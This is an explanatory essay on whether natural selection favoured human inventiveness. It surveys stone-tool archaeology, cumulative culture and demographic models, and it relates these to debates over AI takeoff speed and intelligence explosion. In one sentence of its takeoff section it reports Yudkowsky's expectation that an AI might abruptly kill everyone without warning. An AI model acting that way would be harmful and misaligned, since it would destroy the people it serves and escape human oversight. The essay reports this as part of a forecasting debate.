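# Did human evolution select for innovation, and what does that imply for AI takeoff speed?

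## What does the question ask, and why does it matter for AI?

Humans invent tools, techniques and ideas on a scale that no other animal approaches. Researchers disagree about why. Natural selection may have favoured inventiveness itself, or inventiveness may have been a by-product of something else that selection favoured, such as skill at copying other people. The disagreement matters for forecasts of artificial intelligence because human evolution is the only known process that has produced minds capable of science and industry. Forecasters have drawn very different lessons from it about how fast AI will improve.

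The question arises because humans seem to have had brains of modern size long before they began to farm. The oldest fossils currently placed in the lineage of *Homo sapiens* come from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco and are about 300,000 years old. Scerri, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa*, note that these people had faces much like ours and brains within today's range of size. Their braincases were longer and less rounded, so the shape of the brain, and possibly the way it worked, went on changing, but its size seems to have stayed the same. In work that UNLV (the University of Nevada, Las Vegas) reported in 2022, two anthropologists disputed another team's claim that brains shrank about 3,000 years ago. They found no change in size over the past 30,000 years and probably none over 300,000. Farming began no earlier than about 11,000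 years ago, so on these dates more than 11,000 generations lived before anyone farmed.

Tools did change in that time. Around 300,000 years ago, toolmakers in Africa largely gave up handaxes and began fixing stone pieces to handles, and by 70,000 years ago people at Blombos Cave in South Africa were making shell beads and engraving ochre. But these changes were so far apart that most people would have seen none in their lifetimes, and Scerri and colleagues note that the general toolkit in some parts of Africa stayed much the same until the end of the last ice age. The archaeologist Colin Renfrew calls this the "sapient paradox". In *Archaeological Evidence for Mind*, Renfrew (2013) asks why villages, towns and cities are only about 10,000 years old if the genetic basis of humankind was in place 200,000 years ago. In *From hominins to humans*, the philosopher Kim Sterelny (2011) puts the delay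 between modern anatomy and recognisably modern behaviour at 100,000 years or more.

### Four claims about invention

An innovation is a new and useful behaviour, tool or idea that others take up. Invention is the act of producing something new and useful. A hunter who devised a better snare and died without showing it to anyone made an invention that never became an innovation, and archaeologists will almost certainly never find evidence of it. Creative capacity is the mental ability to produce new ideas, whether or not anyone uses it to change anything.

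With those terms in place, the statement that early humans were "inventive" could mean any of four things:

- They could invent.
- They did invent.
- Inventing raised the reproductive success of the individual who did it.
- Natural selection built the human mind for inventing.

Writers often conflate these claims. Each depends on the ones above it, at least if selection works through individuals, but none implies the next.

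O'Connor argues in *You're Not Smarter Than a Caveman* that someone from 50,000 years ago could learn calculus if taught, because 50,000 years is too short a time for evolution to have changed the brain much. But nobody did calculus then, so we can't infer what people did from what they could have learned. The example is also weaker evidence of inventive ability than it seems, because many people can learn calculus from a teacher but very few could have invented it.

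A capacity can also be necessary for a change without explaining when the change came. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) accepts that modern behaviour depended on a sophisticated mind, and doubts that *Homo erectus* could have invented the bow and arrow. But it asks whether human mental capacity varied at the right time to account for the new behaviour. If it did not, the explanation must be something else that did, such as population size or contact between populations.

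The last two claims on the list are about natural selection. Selection happens when individuals differ in some trait, offspring tend to inherit it, and those who have it leave more surviving offspring than those who do not. Biologists use "fitness" to mean reproductive success relative to others in the population. Small differences in fitness compound over generations. If the carriers of some gene variant raise 1 per cent more children than everyone else, then in the simplest model the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 1 per cent each generation. The variant goes from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in about 920 generations. At 25 years per generation, that is 23,000 years, a small part of our species' history.

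A trait can spread without helping the animals that have it. Blood is red because haemoglobin, the molecule that carries its oxygen, is red. Animals with better oxygen transport survived and bred, and the colour came with the molecule. So there was selection for carrying oxygen, and redness was a by-product. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine changing one property while keeping the other fixed. An animal whose blood carried oxygen equally well but was another colour would have done just as well, apart from any effects on camouflage or blushing, while an animal whose blood was red but carried no oxygen would have died.

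The same test works for invention. Evolution selected for inventiveness if, among people alike in strength, memory and skill at copying, the more inventive ones raised more children. If they didn't, inventiveness could still have spread as a by-product of selection for memory, copying or another ability that relied on the same brain. A benefit to the group isn't enough to show selection for inventiveness, because neighbours may gain as much from a new tool as its inventor does. In the comments on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, one reader raises the same issue about culture in general, asking whether a mutation that gave a single monkey a little culture would lead it to have more children.

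Even if inventing gave people a reproductive advantage, the fourth claim, that selection built the mind for inventing, would remain open. People may have invented too rarely, or the talent may have been too weakly inherited, for the advantage to shape the brain. The fourth claim is about history, so an advantage observed today cannot establish it on its own.

### Learning from others

People acquire behaviour through individual learning, which means working something out for oneself, and social learning, which means picking it up from others by imitation, teaching or language. Individual learning takes time and carries some risk. For example, an animal can find out which berries are edible by trying them itself, but copying what its mother eats is safer.

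Social learning lets people build up knowledge over generations until no one could invent it alone, a process called cumulative culture. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, a paper on the evolution of culture, argues that by inventing and selecting ideas over many generations, people of fairly modest intelligence can produce things far more sophisticated than any single genius could. Even the dinner fork and the paper clip were developed through a series of poorer versions.

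The same paper describes a case in which people do better by copying faithfully than by reasoning and experimenting on their own. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it edible, but the amounts of poison that do lasting harm are too small to taste. A cook who judged by taste alone could sensibly conclude that half the work was pointless, skip it, and slowly poison the family.

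Copying accuracy also determines how long knowledge lasts. If each learner gets a skill right with probability *p*, a skill passed from one person to the next reaches an average of 1/(1 − *p*) people, counting its inventor, before someone gets it wrong. That is ten people at 90 per cent accuracy and twenty at 95 per cent. Ngo uses this example to explain why a modest improvement in copying could greatly increase how much culture a species accumulates. Poor copying could also explain how creative people left a nearly static record, since their inventions would have kept getting lost.

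### The intelligence explosion and takeoff speed

The idea that machine intelligence might be used to improve itself goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could be put to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. In the better-known *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

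An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds up the next. Good's argument shows how such a loop could start, but whether it accelerates depends on how much further improvement each improvement produces. Suppose a first round of redesign adds ten points to some measure of ability. If every later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds twenty points. If every later round adds 50% more than the one before, the total grows without limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on AI risk since the early 2000s, starts from Good's paragraph in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and treats the problem as one of returns on "cognitive reinvestment". Returns to cognition are the extra ability, fitness or research output that a given improvement to a mind produces.

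Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or how fast its effects on the world grow. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compares two ways of measuring it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (A companion version requires an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.) The four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins, because any four years that include a one-year doubling will normally show a doubling too.

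"Slow" is a misleading name for a takeoff that meets Christiano's test, because it could easily be over within a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate. World output grows at about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. The test is about whether a period of very rapid growth would give the world warning before growth becomes overwhelming.

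Economic output may also fail to track AI's abilities. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI might improve gradually and still fail Christiano's test if its share of the economy stays tiny until late. Suppose AI produces one fifty-thousandth of world output, that amount grows tenfold every year, and all other output stays constant. After four years, total output is up by only a fifth, but a year later it is three times its starting level. The economy more than doubles in the fifth year even though AI's own output grew at the same rate throughout. Yudkowsky's objection is grimmer. In his comments on the essay that contains the test, which open Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he expected growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI abruptly killed everyone, so there would be no warning in the output figures.

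Takeoff speed matters because people and institutions do not speed up along with technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI that can replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. As an illustration, the paper imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. A slower takeoff leaves time to try safety methods on weaker systems and write laws before the strongest systems arrive.

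### Three inferences from weak selection

People have drawn three conclusions about AI from the premise that natural selection favoured innovation only weakly, or hardly at all. One is about the path of progress, one is about how far it can go, and one is about what sets it off, so one can accept any of them and reject the others.

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) infers that AI progress will be smooth. He argues that humans pulled away from chimpanzees abruptly because evolution had not been selecting for the ability to make technology or accumulate culture, so large gains were easy once it began to. AI developers select for usefulness all along, so usefulness should rise without a comparable jump. Ngo later named this the changing selection pressures argument.

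*AI can go far beyond us.* The premise comes from Yudkowsky, who wrote in the comments on Christiano's essay that brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people turned out to be general enough to build nuclear plants. If our ability to do research is a side effect of evolving for other tasks, the best human scientists don't show how good at research a mind can be. Developers who train AI directly for research could get much further. Like the argument for smooth progress, this one requires the fourth claim on the list to be false or nearly false, meaning that evolution selected humans for inventing only slightly or not at all.

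*Thinkers alone do not cause an explosion.* Early humans had capable minds for hundreds of thousands of years, and no explosion followed. Something besides thinking power must have been missing, and a population of artificial thinkers might lack it too. This inference depends on our ancestors having been able to invent but mostly not doing so. The physicist David Deutsch (2019) provides the first step in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, where he argues that our ancestors were "barely people" for most of the species' history, though not because their brains were inadequate. The AI researcher François Chollet reaches a similar conclusion about AI by considering humans today. In a summary quoted by Crivello in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet argues that the bottleneck on human intelligence is now our environment rather than our brains, and that most of our intelligence resides in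 our civilisation, which has been improving itself for a long time.

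## How slow was technological change before farming?

The claim that capable people lived for hundreds of thousands of years with barely changing technology rests mostly on stone tools, because stone lasts and most other materials rot. *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years* (Paige and Perreault, 2023) points out that chipped stone is the only evidence of technological change that covers all of hominin evolution. (Hominins are humans and our extinct relatives, back to the split from the ancestors of chimpanzees.) Stone tools are also fairly easy to compare across periods, because toolmakers have always made them by knocking off flakes and have mostly used them for cutting, scraping and piercing.

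### From the first flakes to the handaxe

The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi 3 in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old. Their makers deliberately struck off sharp-edged flakes more than 10 centimetres long, and most likely belonged to *Kenyanthropus* or *Australopithecus* rather than to our own genus, *Homo*. Archaeologists rarely find the first example of anything, so stone toolmaking is almost certainly older. In *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, Key (2026) uses the ages of known sites to estimate that it began about 3.9 million years ago.

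Oldowan tools appear about 2.9 million years ago at Nyayanga in Kenya, and later across much of Africa. Hominins held a lump of stone (the core) in one hand, hit it with a hammerstone and used the flakes that came off as knives. Some toolmakers were more skilful than others, but the basic method stayed the same for more than a million years. George Washington University's *Stone Tools Through Generations* (2025) describes an unusually long run of it at Namorotukunan, also in Kenya, from about 2.75 to 2.44 million years ago. Toolmakers there kept to the method for some 300,000 years, about as long as our own species has existed, through droughts and wildfires.

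In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) concluded that African hominins made stone tools continuously from about 3.3 to 1.5 million years ago, rather than repeatedly losing the method. They based this on earlier studies and on their own analysis of dates for 91 Oldowan sites in Africa, which had four gaps of roughly 90,000 to 180,000 years. They tested whether any gap was longer than expected from the spacing of neighbouring sites. None was significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold, though the closest came to 7 per cent. The test is too coarse to detect a loss that lasted ten or twenty thousand years.

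It also can't distinguish copying from repeated invention, as Key and colleagues acknowledge. Proffitt, de Sousa Medeiros and colleagues (2025) found in *Flake production* that capuchin monkeys in Brazil make sharp flakes by accident when they crack nuts, and that these flakes resemble those of early hominins. The anthropologist David Braun, who worked on the Namorotukunan finds, says in 404 Media's *Advanced 2.5 Million-Year-Old Tools May Rewrite Human History* that constant reinvention was a very reasonable explanation while the known sites were sporadic. The distinction affects how inventive we should think early hominins were. If they passed the method down, they copied it well for a million years but improved it little, whereas if they kept reinventing it, invention was common but didn't accumulate.

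Around 1.76 million years ago, toolmakers in East Africa began flaking large pieces of stone on both faces to make handaxes, which are usually pointed or oval, and cleavers, which have a broad cutting edge. Archaeologists call this technology Acheulean, and nearly all of them credit *Homo erectus* with starting it. People were still making handaxes about 300,000 years ago, more than 55,000 generations later.

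Other technologies also appeared during the handaxe period. Key lists systematic bone toolmaking by 1.5 million years ago, barbed bone points by 800,000, fire use by 780,000 at the latest, and wooden spears, digging sticks and structures by at least 400,000. A toolmaker from the early Acheulean would have found much that was unfamiliar in a camp of 400,000 years ago, but the changes archaeologists can detect were typically hundreds of thousands of years apart.

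### Were handaxes cultural?

The handaxe's long persistence would be poor evidence about inventiveness if people made handaxes partly by instinct. In *The acheulean handaxe*, Corbey, Jagich and colleagues (2016) propose that the tool's form was at least partly under genetic control, "more like a bird's song than a Beatles' tune". They concede that the vast majority of archaeologists disagree.

Hosfield, Cole and McNabb, in *Less of a Birds Song than a Hard Rock Ensemble*, summarise the case for a genetic explanation of handaxes before responding to it. Handaxes kept much the same form in very different environments, and for far longer than one would expect of a cultural tradition. If the form was passed on by copying, errors should have built up faster than the finds suggest. Handaxe traditions also seem to stop at the Movius Line, a boundary in Asia, and Corbey and colleagues think non-cultural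 causes explain this more simply.

Something must have kept handaxes within a limited range of sizes, because uncorrected copying errors would have added up to enormous changes. Suppose every maker copied the length of an earlier handaxe with a random error of 3 per cent, and nothing corrected the errors. Random errors accumulate with the square root of the number of copies, so over a million years, or 40,000 generations, the length would typically drift by a factor of about 400 in one direction or the other. A 15-centimetre handaxe would have ended up either less than half a millimetre long or about 60 metres long.

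Genes could have kept handaxe shapes similar, but so could usefulness, since a handaxe has to be light enough to lift. Hosfield and colleagues accept that handaxe shapes cluster, but argue that a hand-held butchery knife can be cultural without varying with the environment, because hands and carcasses are much the same everywhere.

Key cites experiments in which teaching helped people learn to make stone tools, and others in which Acheulean techniques took a long time to learn. Culture therefore seems the more likely explanation, but needing to learn a skill doesn't rule out a genetic contribution, since many songbirds also have to learn their songs. Researchers can't look for the genes because they have no DNA from the toolmakers. Under either explanation, the handaxe is weak evidence that its makers couldn't invent. An instinct to make handaxes would have required no invention, and people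 who learned the design would have had little reason to change a tool that already worked.

### Prepared cores and fire

In the later Acheulean, some knappers began shaping the core first, so that a single blow would free a flake of the size and form they wanted. Large Victoria West cores from South Africa show this planning about 900,000 years ago. The best-known version, the Levallois method, was in use in Kenya and South Africa by 320,000 to 280,000 years ago. The idea may have grown out of handaxe making. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank*, a study of Jaljulia in Israel, describes handaxes from which knappers had struck a planned flake, and notes that many other Acheulean sites have them. If so, the development from Victoria West cores to Levallois took something like 600,000 years.

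Prepared cores mark the start of the Middle Stone Age, the African period in which *Homo sapiens* appears and toolkits begin to differ from region to region. They stayed in use for a long time. In parts of Africa, Scerri and colleagues found a stable general toolkit that lasted for well over 200,000 years, until the end of the last ice age.

New finds can greatly change the estimated date of a technology, as has happened with fire-making. Hominins may have used natural fires more than a million years ago, but making fire is a separate skill. The University of Liverpool's *Research shows humans making fire 350,000 years earlier than thought* (2025) describes evidence from Barnham, in Suffolk, England, that people could make fire more than 400,000 years ago. The previous oldest evidence, from northern France, was about 50,000 years old. At Barnham, archaeologists found a patch of heated clay,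 handaxes shattered by heat and two small pieces of pyrite, a mineral that gives off sparks when struck with flint. Nature Asia (2025) is cautious in its conclusion, saying that the people there may have understood what pyrite could do.

An earlier date for fire-making makes early people look more inventive, but it also lengthens the time in which they did little with it that archaeologists can detect. The oldest evidence is 350,000 years older than the next oldest. We can't tell from one site in Suffolk whether people made fire throughout that gap and left no recognisable trace, or lost the skill and later reinvented it.

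### Counting the steps

Labels such as "Oldowan" and "Acheulean" are a crude way to measure change, because each covers tools of varying difficulty. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) instead counted the steps that went into making each tool. Their list has 33 possible steps, including heating the stone so that it flakes better, shaping the back of the core and switching to a soft hammer. They used published descriptions of the finds to code each step as present or absent. The score is the number of different techniques, so striking the same kind of blow fifty times adds only one point.

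The purpose was to find out when toolmaking became too complicated for individuals to work out alone. As a baseline, Paige and Perreault used tools made by living primates such as chimpanzees, and tools from experiments in which inexperienced people flaked stone or knappers struck flakes at random. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the results for three periods:

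| Period | Steps per toolmaking sequence | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 1–6 | Within it |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 | Overlaps and slightly exceeds it |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5–18 | Rises well above it |

Scientific American's two extreme examples are a 2.6-million-year-old flake from Ethiopia that took three steps to make and a blade from Finland, about 10,000 years old, that took 19 by the magazine's count. Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins depended on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago. That is about 300,000 years before the oldest fossils of *Homo sapiens*, and possibly before our ancestors separated from those of the Neanderthals. So knowledge had probably been building up for more than half a million years before anyone farmed.

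The date is best read as the latest at which accumulation could have begun. People can hand down simple techniques as well as complicated ones, and they may have built up knowledge of plants or woodworking while their stone tools were still simple enough for a beginner to make. The size of the later increase is less certain. The 2023 dataset has no sites from South America, Asia or West Africa, and most of its collections date from the last few thousand years, which gives that period more chances to include an unusually complicated tool. Large collections are also more likely to contain rare techniques, and archaeologists tend to write more about a site's most advanced pieces than about its plain ones.

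Another measure of complexity puts more of the change earlier. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* compares how deeply actions nest within one another, as when a knapper prepares an edge in order to strike a flake in order to thin a handaxe. Chimpanzee tool use had less nesting than human toolmaking, and Oldowan toolmaking had less than Acheulean. By this measure, the handaxe was a larger advance than a maximum of seven steps suggests.

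### A revolution or a slow build-up?

Art, ornaments and elaborate tools become much more common after about 70,000 years ago. Archaeologists have argued for decades about whether this was a revolution, and Stibbard-Hawkes (2025), in *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*, reviews the dispute. The archaeologist Richard Klein holds that indisputable art and ornaments appeared only 50,000 to 40,000 years ago because fully developed language appeared then, following a change in the brain. Supporters of a gradual build-up reply that the supposed signs of modern behaviour are much older and turned up one at a time, many of them in Africa. These are some of the dates that Stibbard-Hawkes gives:

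| Find | Age in years | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Carved mussel shell | 540,000–440,000 | Java |
| Wooden structure with joints | 476,000 | Zambia |
| Tools with handles | At least 280,000, perhaps 500,000 | Africa |
| Ochre pigment | 295,000, perhaps older | Kenya |
| Shell beads | At least 142,000 | North Africa |
| Paintings of wild pigs | 45,500 | Sulawesi |
| Carved ivory figure | 35,000 | Germany |

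Klein's side can discount some of this evidence. No similar object is known from anywhere near the carved shell's time, and people may have used ochre as glue, camouflage or insect repellent. The Neanderthal evidence is harder to discount. Neanderthals were processing pigment 200,000 to 250,000 years ago and making pitch glue by 200,000 years ago, and their ancestors had separated from ours by at least 400,000 years ago. If these finds reflect modern mental abilities, either both lineages inherited those abilities from a common ancestor or each evolved them separately, and a mutation in our own lineage 50,000 years ago explains neither case.

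Stibbard-Hawkes reports that opinion has moved over the past decade towards the view that change was gradual. Some researchers no longer think a change in the brain is needed to explain modern behaviour. Sterelny, for instance, treats this behaviour as a collective ability to keep and improve information, which depends on how people organise their social lives.

The size of Renfrew's sapient paradox depends on who is right. If Klein is, people with fully modern minds lived for about 40,000 years before anyone farmed. The delay may have been several times longer if the gradualists are right.

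Both sides can accept that the pace of change increased. People in southern Africa made Still Bay points, which are stone points worked on both faces, from about 77,000 to 70,000 years ago. That tradition lasted about 7,000 years, compared with 1.4 million for the handaxe. Part of the contrast may come from dating, because archaeologists can recognise a short-lived tradition only where their dates are precise enough. But some innovations did disappear. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2009) describes complex tools and symbolic objects in Africa after 100,000 years ago as ephemeral, and suggests that populations grew and then collapsed.

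### What archaeologists cannot find

The case for a late revolution assumes that people capable of art would have made some of it in stone or bone. The archaeologist Steven Mithen has called it "intuitively unlikely" that they would have made none. Stibbard-Hawkes tested the assumption on three peoples whose abilities nobody doubts: the Hadza of Tanzania, the Mbuti of Congo and the G//ana of Botswana. All three lived mainly by hunting and gathering when ethnographers listed their possessions. The lists cover 256 artefacts, with 362 components in 48 materials.

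All three groups have rituals, music and complex languages, but they would leave very little lasting evidence of symbolism. Mbuti bark cloth rots, and Hadza dolls of unfired clay crumble. Stibbard-Hawkes found that, excluding materials the groups got by trade, few artefacts had parts with a good chance of surviving. Those that did were disproportionately tools for preparing food and working materials. An archaeologist digging up such a camp in 100,000 years might well conclude that its inhabitants had practical skills but no art.

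The decay of perishable materials is a strong reason not to infer that people lacked an ability because the objects are missing. It is a weaker objection to the claim that behaviour changed, because perishable materials also rotted after 50,000 years ago, yet durable art became common. For the objection to hold, decay would have to explain that increase too. It might explain some of it, since older objects have had longer to decay.

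Practical inventions also disappear from the archaeological record. Where plant materials survive, fibre artefacts outnumber stone tools by about 20 to 1, so stone may be only a small fraction of what people made. Knots, nets, baskets and clothing could have improved greatly without leaving any evidence. Knowledge of how to track an animal or remove the poison from a plant is not preserved as an object at all.

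Coarse dating hides changes even in stone tools. The best estimates for the African Oldowan sites run from 2.90 to 1.47 million years ago, but the margins of error extend that range to between 3.44 and 1.26 million. A technique could have spread across a region, lasted for a thousand years and died out within the margin of error of a single date. A tradition that looks steady could therefore include many improvements that people made and then lost.

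### What was slow

Stone toolmaking changed extremely slowly. Between 3.3 million and 600,000 years ago, the top of Paige and Perreault's range rose from six toolmaking steps to seven. That is one extra step in 2.7 million years, or more than 100,000 generations. Over the next 600,000 years, it rose by another eleven steps, an average of about one every 55,000 years. There may have been faster bursts, but even at ten times the average rate, a new step would have appeared only about once every 220 generations. By comparison, Richerson and colleagues put the first states only about 5,000 years after the origins of agriculture.

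We can also be fairly confident that, before about 100,000 years ago, few improvements in durable technology both spread widely and lasted. This claim covers only materials that survive, so the loss of wooden and fibre objects does not undermine it.

The evidence gives almost no guidance on how often people had new ideas. Somebody may have invented a better knot 200,000 years ago, and a hundred others may have reinvented it after their neighbours forgot it, but the stone tools would look the same either way.

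## Could capable minds have produced such slow change?

Archaeologists can detect a new technique only if someone invented it, other people took it up and later generations kept using it. Slow change in stone tools could therefore mean that people invented very little, or that they invented a good deal and lost nearly all of it. The number of lasting innovations in each generation is the product of four quantities:

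*people × inventions per person × chance that an invention spreads × chance that people then retain it*

These quantities multiply, so if any one of them is very small, the total stays near zero. The table gives made-up figures for four populations of 100,000 people. Each would produce about one lasting innovation every 2,000 generations, close to the average rate at which the most complicated toolmaking gained steps over the past 600,000 years.

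| What is scarce | Inventions per person | Chance of spreading | Chance of lasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Contact between groups | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 |
| Retention | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million |
| Somewhat scarce throughout | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

If inventions are scarce, somebody makes one every 20 generations, whereas if contact or retention is scarce, people make 5,000 in every generation. An archaeologist would find the same tools in both cases. The bottom row shows that several moderately small quantities can have the same effect as a single extremely small one.

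In practice the quantities depend on one another. A small, scattered population has fewer inventors, fewer people to copy them, and fewer neighbours who could reteach a skill that a group has forgotten. Most research in this field concerns how people copy and select ideas, and *Not by transmission alone* argues that the field has neglected invention. The resulting models are better at explaining how people could lose inventions than at estimating how many they made.

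### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, argue that inventing is mostly something societies do. They write that an innovation no more depends on a particular genius than a thought depends on a particular neuron. Innovations come from many people learning from one another, in a network they call a collective brain. They argue against the view, which they attribute to the psychologist Steven Pinker, that complex ideas arise when "some person knuckles down, racks his brain" and comes up with something.

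Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that new ideas come mainly from lucky accidents, combinations of existing ideas, and small improvements. How fast they come depends on how many people each learner can learn from, how accurately people copy, and how much their attempts differ. Differences help because learners can pick out the few attempts that improve on the original and ignore the many that make it worse. Too much contact can slow innovation, because the attempts become too similar when everyone copies the same expert, but Muthukrishna and Henrich think real societies are still far from that point.

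Muthukrishna and Henrich rely mainly on historical examples because, they acknowledge, they know of no systematic comparison of the sources of innovation. At least 22 people made incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan. Darwin and Wallace reached the idea of natural selection separately, after reading some of the same books and travelling among islands. Individuals can still matter in such cases. Charles Goodyear discovered how to harden rubber when some of it touched a hot stove, but he recognised the value of the accident because he already knew what was wrong with ordinary rubber.

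People with undoubtedly modern minds can also be slow to improve a tool. *The cultural evolution of technology*, by Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, describes the axes that Europeans brought to North America in the seventeenth century. These axes had a light, rounded back, which made them hard to swing accurately and useless for driving wedges. Blacksmiths gradually replaced it with a heavy, flat back, and this modest change took at least a century to arise and spread. European shipbuilders took more than 500 years to develop the modern rudder.

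Boyd and colleagues also describe Sir John Franklin's expedition to find the Northwest Passage in the 1840s. Its ships spent two winters trapped in Arctic ice, the second at King William Island, and everyone died of starvation and scurvy. Inuit had lived around the island for at least 700 years. Franklin's crew had the same mental abilities as the Inuit but could not work out how to live there. Two winters is too short a time to be good evidence about what a whole population could invent over many generations, but the episode does show that one generation can replace very little of a people's technology by thinking.

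### Small copying errors

Accurate copying helps an invention spread further and last longer. In Ngo's example of a skill that passes from one person to the next, raising accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent roughly doubles the number of successful copies, from 9 to 19.

Complicated skills are lost sooner because there are more steps to get wrong. If learners copy each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, a five-step technique survives each handover 95 per cent of the time and lasts about 19 handovers on average, while an eighteen-step technique survives 83 per cent of the time and lasts about 5. People who copied this accurately could keep simple tools for a long time and still lose most of the complicated ones they invented.

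One person can teach a skill to several others, so real skills don't pass along a single chain. Suppose each practitioner tries to teach an average of 1.1 people. At 90 per cent accuracy, 100 practitioners produce 99 successors, and the skill slowly dies out. At 95 per cent accuracy, they produce between 104 and 105, and after 100 generations the skill has about 80 times as many practitioners, if there are enough people to learn it. A small improvement in copying can therefore make a skill spread when it would otherwise have disappeared. Doubling the number of inventions would not have the same effect, because people would still go on to lose them if copying remained too poor.

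Muthukrishna and Henrich simulated the evolution of brains and learning and found, as earlier models had, that knowledge accumulated over the generations only when copying was highly accurate. They list several things besides better brains that make copying more accurate, including more patient teachers, a longer childhood, better language and simpler ways of doing the task.

### The Tasmanian model

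Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, showed how a population could lose skills without any change in its members' abilities. In the model, each person tries to copy the most skilled member of the previous generation. Most learners fall short, typically by an amount α, which is larger for skills that are harder to learn. But results vary, with a spread β, so occasionally a learner surpasses the teacher, and the next generation copies that person. With more learners, the best one is likely to be more skilled.

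If *N* people are learning, the average level of skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the constant 0.577 comes from the shape of the curve Henrich chose for the learners' results. Skill improves only if *N* is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577). That requires about 620 learners when the typical loss is seven times the spread, and about 1,670 when it is eight times.

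Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 800 learners for any one skill. He starts from a population of about 4,000, leaves out children and older people, and halves the remainder because men and women did different work. On these figures, Tasmanians would have kept improving the easier of those two skills while gradually losing the harder one.

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, whereas Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. Excavations suggest that some of the difference arose because Tasmanians lost tools they once had. At Rocky Cape, on Tasmania's coast, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared. Meanwhile, stone tools became somewhat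 finer, as the model predicts for a simpler technology.

A harsh climate doesn't explain the Tasmanians' small toolkit. The peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, lived in a colder place and hunted similar animals, but they had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn canoes. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians, and they stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

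The model also explains why useful skills might not return once lost. Henrich argues that individuals could reinvent them repeatedly, but with too few learners, each reinvention would disappear too quickly for archaeologists to have much chance of finding it. If so, a tool's absence from the archaeological record for thousands of years does not show that nobody in that time was clever enough to think of it.

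Other cases support this conclusion without depending on the equation. Boyd and colleagues report that the Polar Inuit lost both the kayak and the bow when a plague killed everyone who knew how to make them. They regained both only when migrants arrived from Baffin Island. The first settlers of the Torres Islands, in the Pacific, must have arrived in seaworthy canoes, but by the early twentieth century their descendants had only flimsy bamboo rafts.

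### Does population size predict technology?

Losses on a few islands show that isolation can limit technology. It is harder to determine whether population size explains the much larger changes of the Stone Age. Researchers have tested this with simulations, surveys and experiments.

The best-known simulation is by Powell, Shennan and Thomas. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) describes its method before criticising it. Learners first copy a parent of the same sex. They can then improve by copying someone else, and are more likely to choose a more skilled person. Larger populations sustained higher levels of skill, as in Henrich's model. The simulated people lived in many separate groups, and Richerson and colleagues explain that small groups with frequent migration between them can behave like one large population.

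Powell, Shennan and Thomas then applied the result to the spread of elaborate tools and art. They used genetic data to estimate when each region of the world reached the population density that Europe had at the start of its Upper Palaeolithic, when such objects became common there. They compared those estimates with the dates when similar objects appeared in each region, and concluded that population could explain much of the difference in timing.

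Kline and Boyd instead studied living traditions, in work summarised by Boyd and colleagues, comparing the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten societies in Oceania. Islands suit this comparison because it is fairly clear who belongs to each population, and these societies had similar environments and a common cultural history. Larger populations had more types of tool and more complicated ones. A relationship as strong as the one between population and number of tool types would arise by chance about once in 200 times. Four of the five societies with little outside contact had fewer tools than their population predicted, and four of the five with a lot of contact had more. The effect of contact was only marginally significant, which is unsurprising with ten cases.

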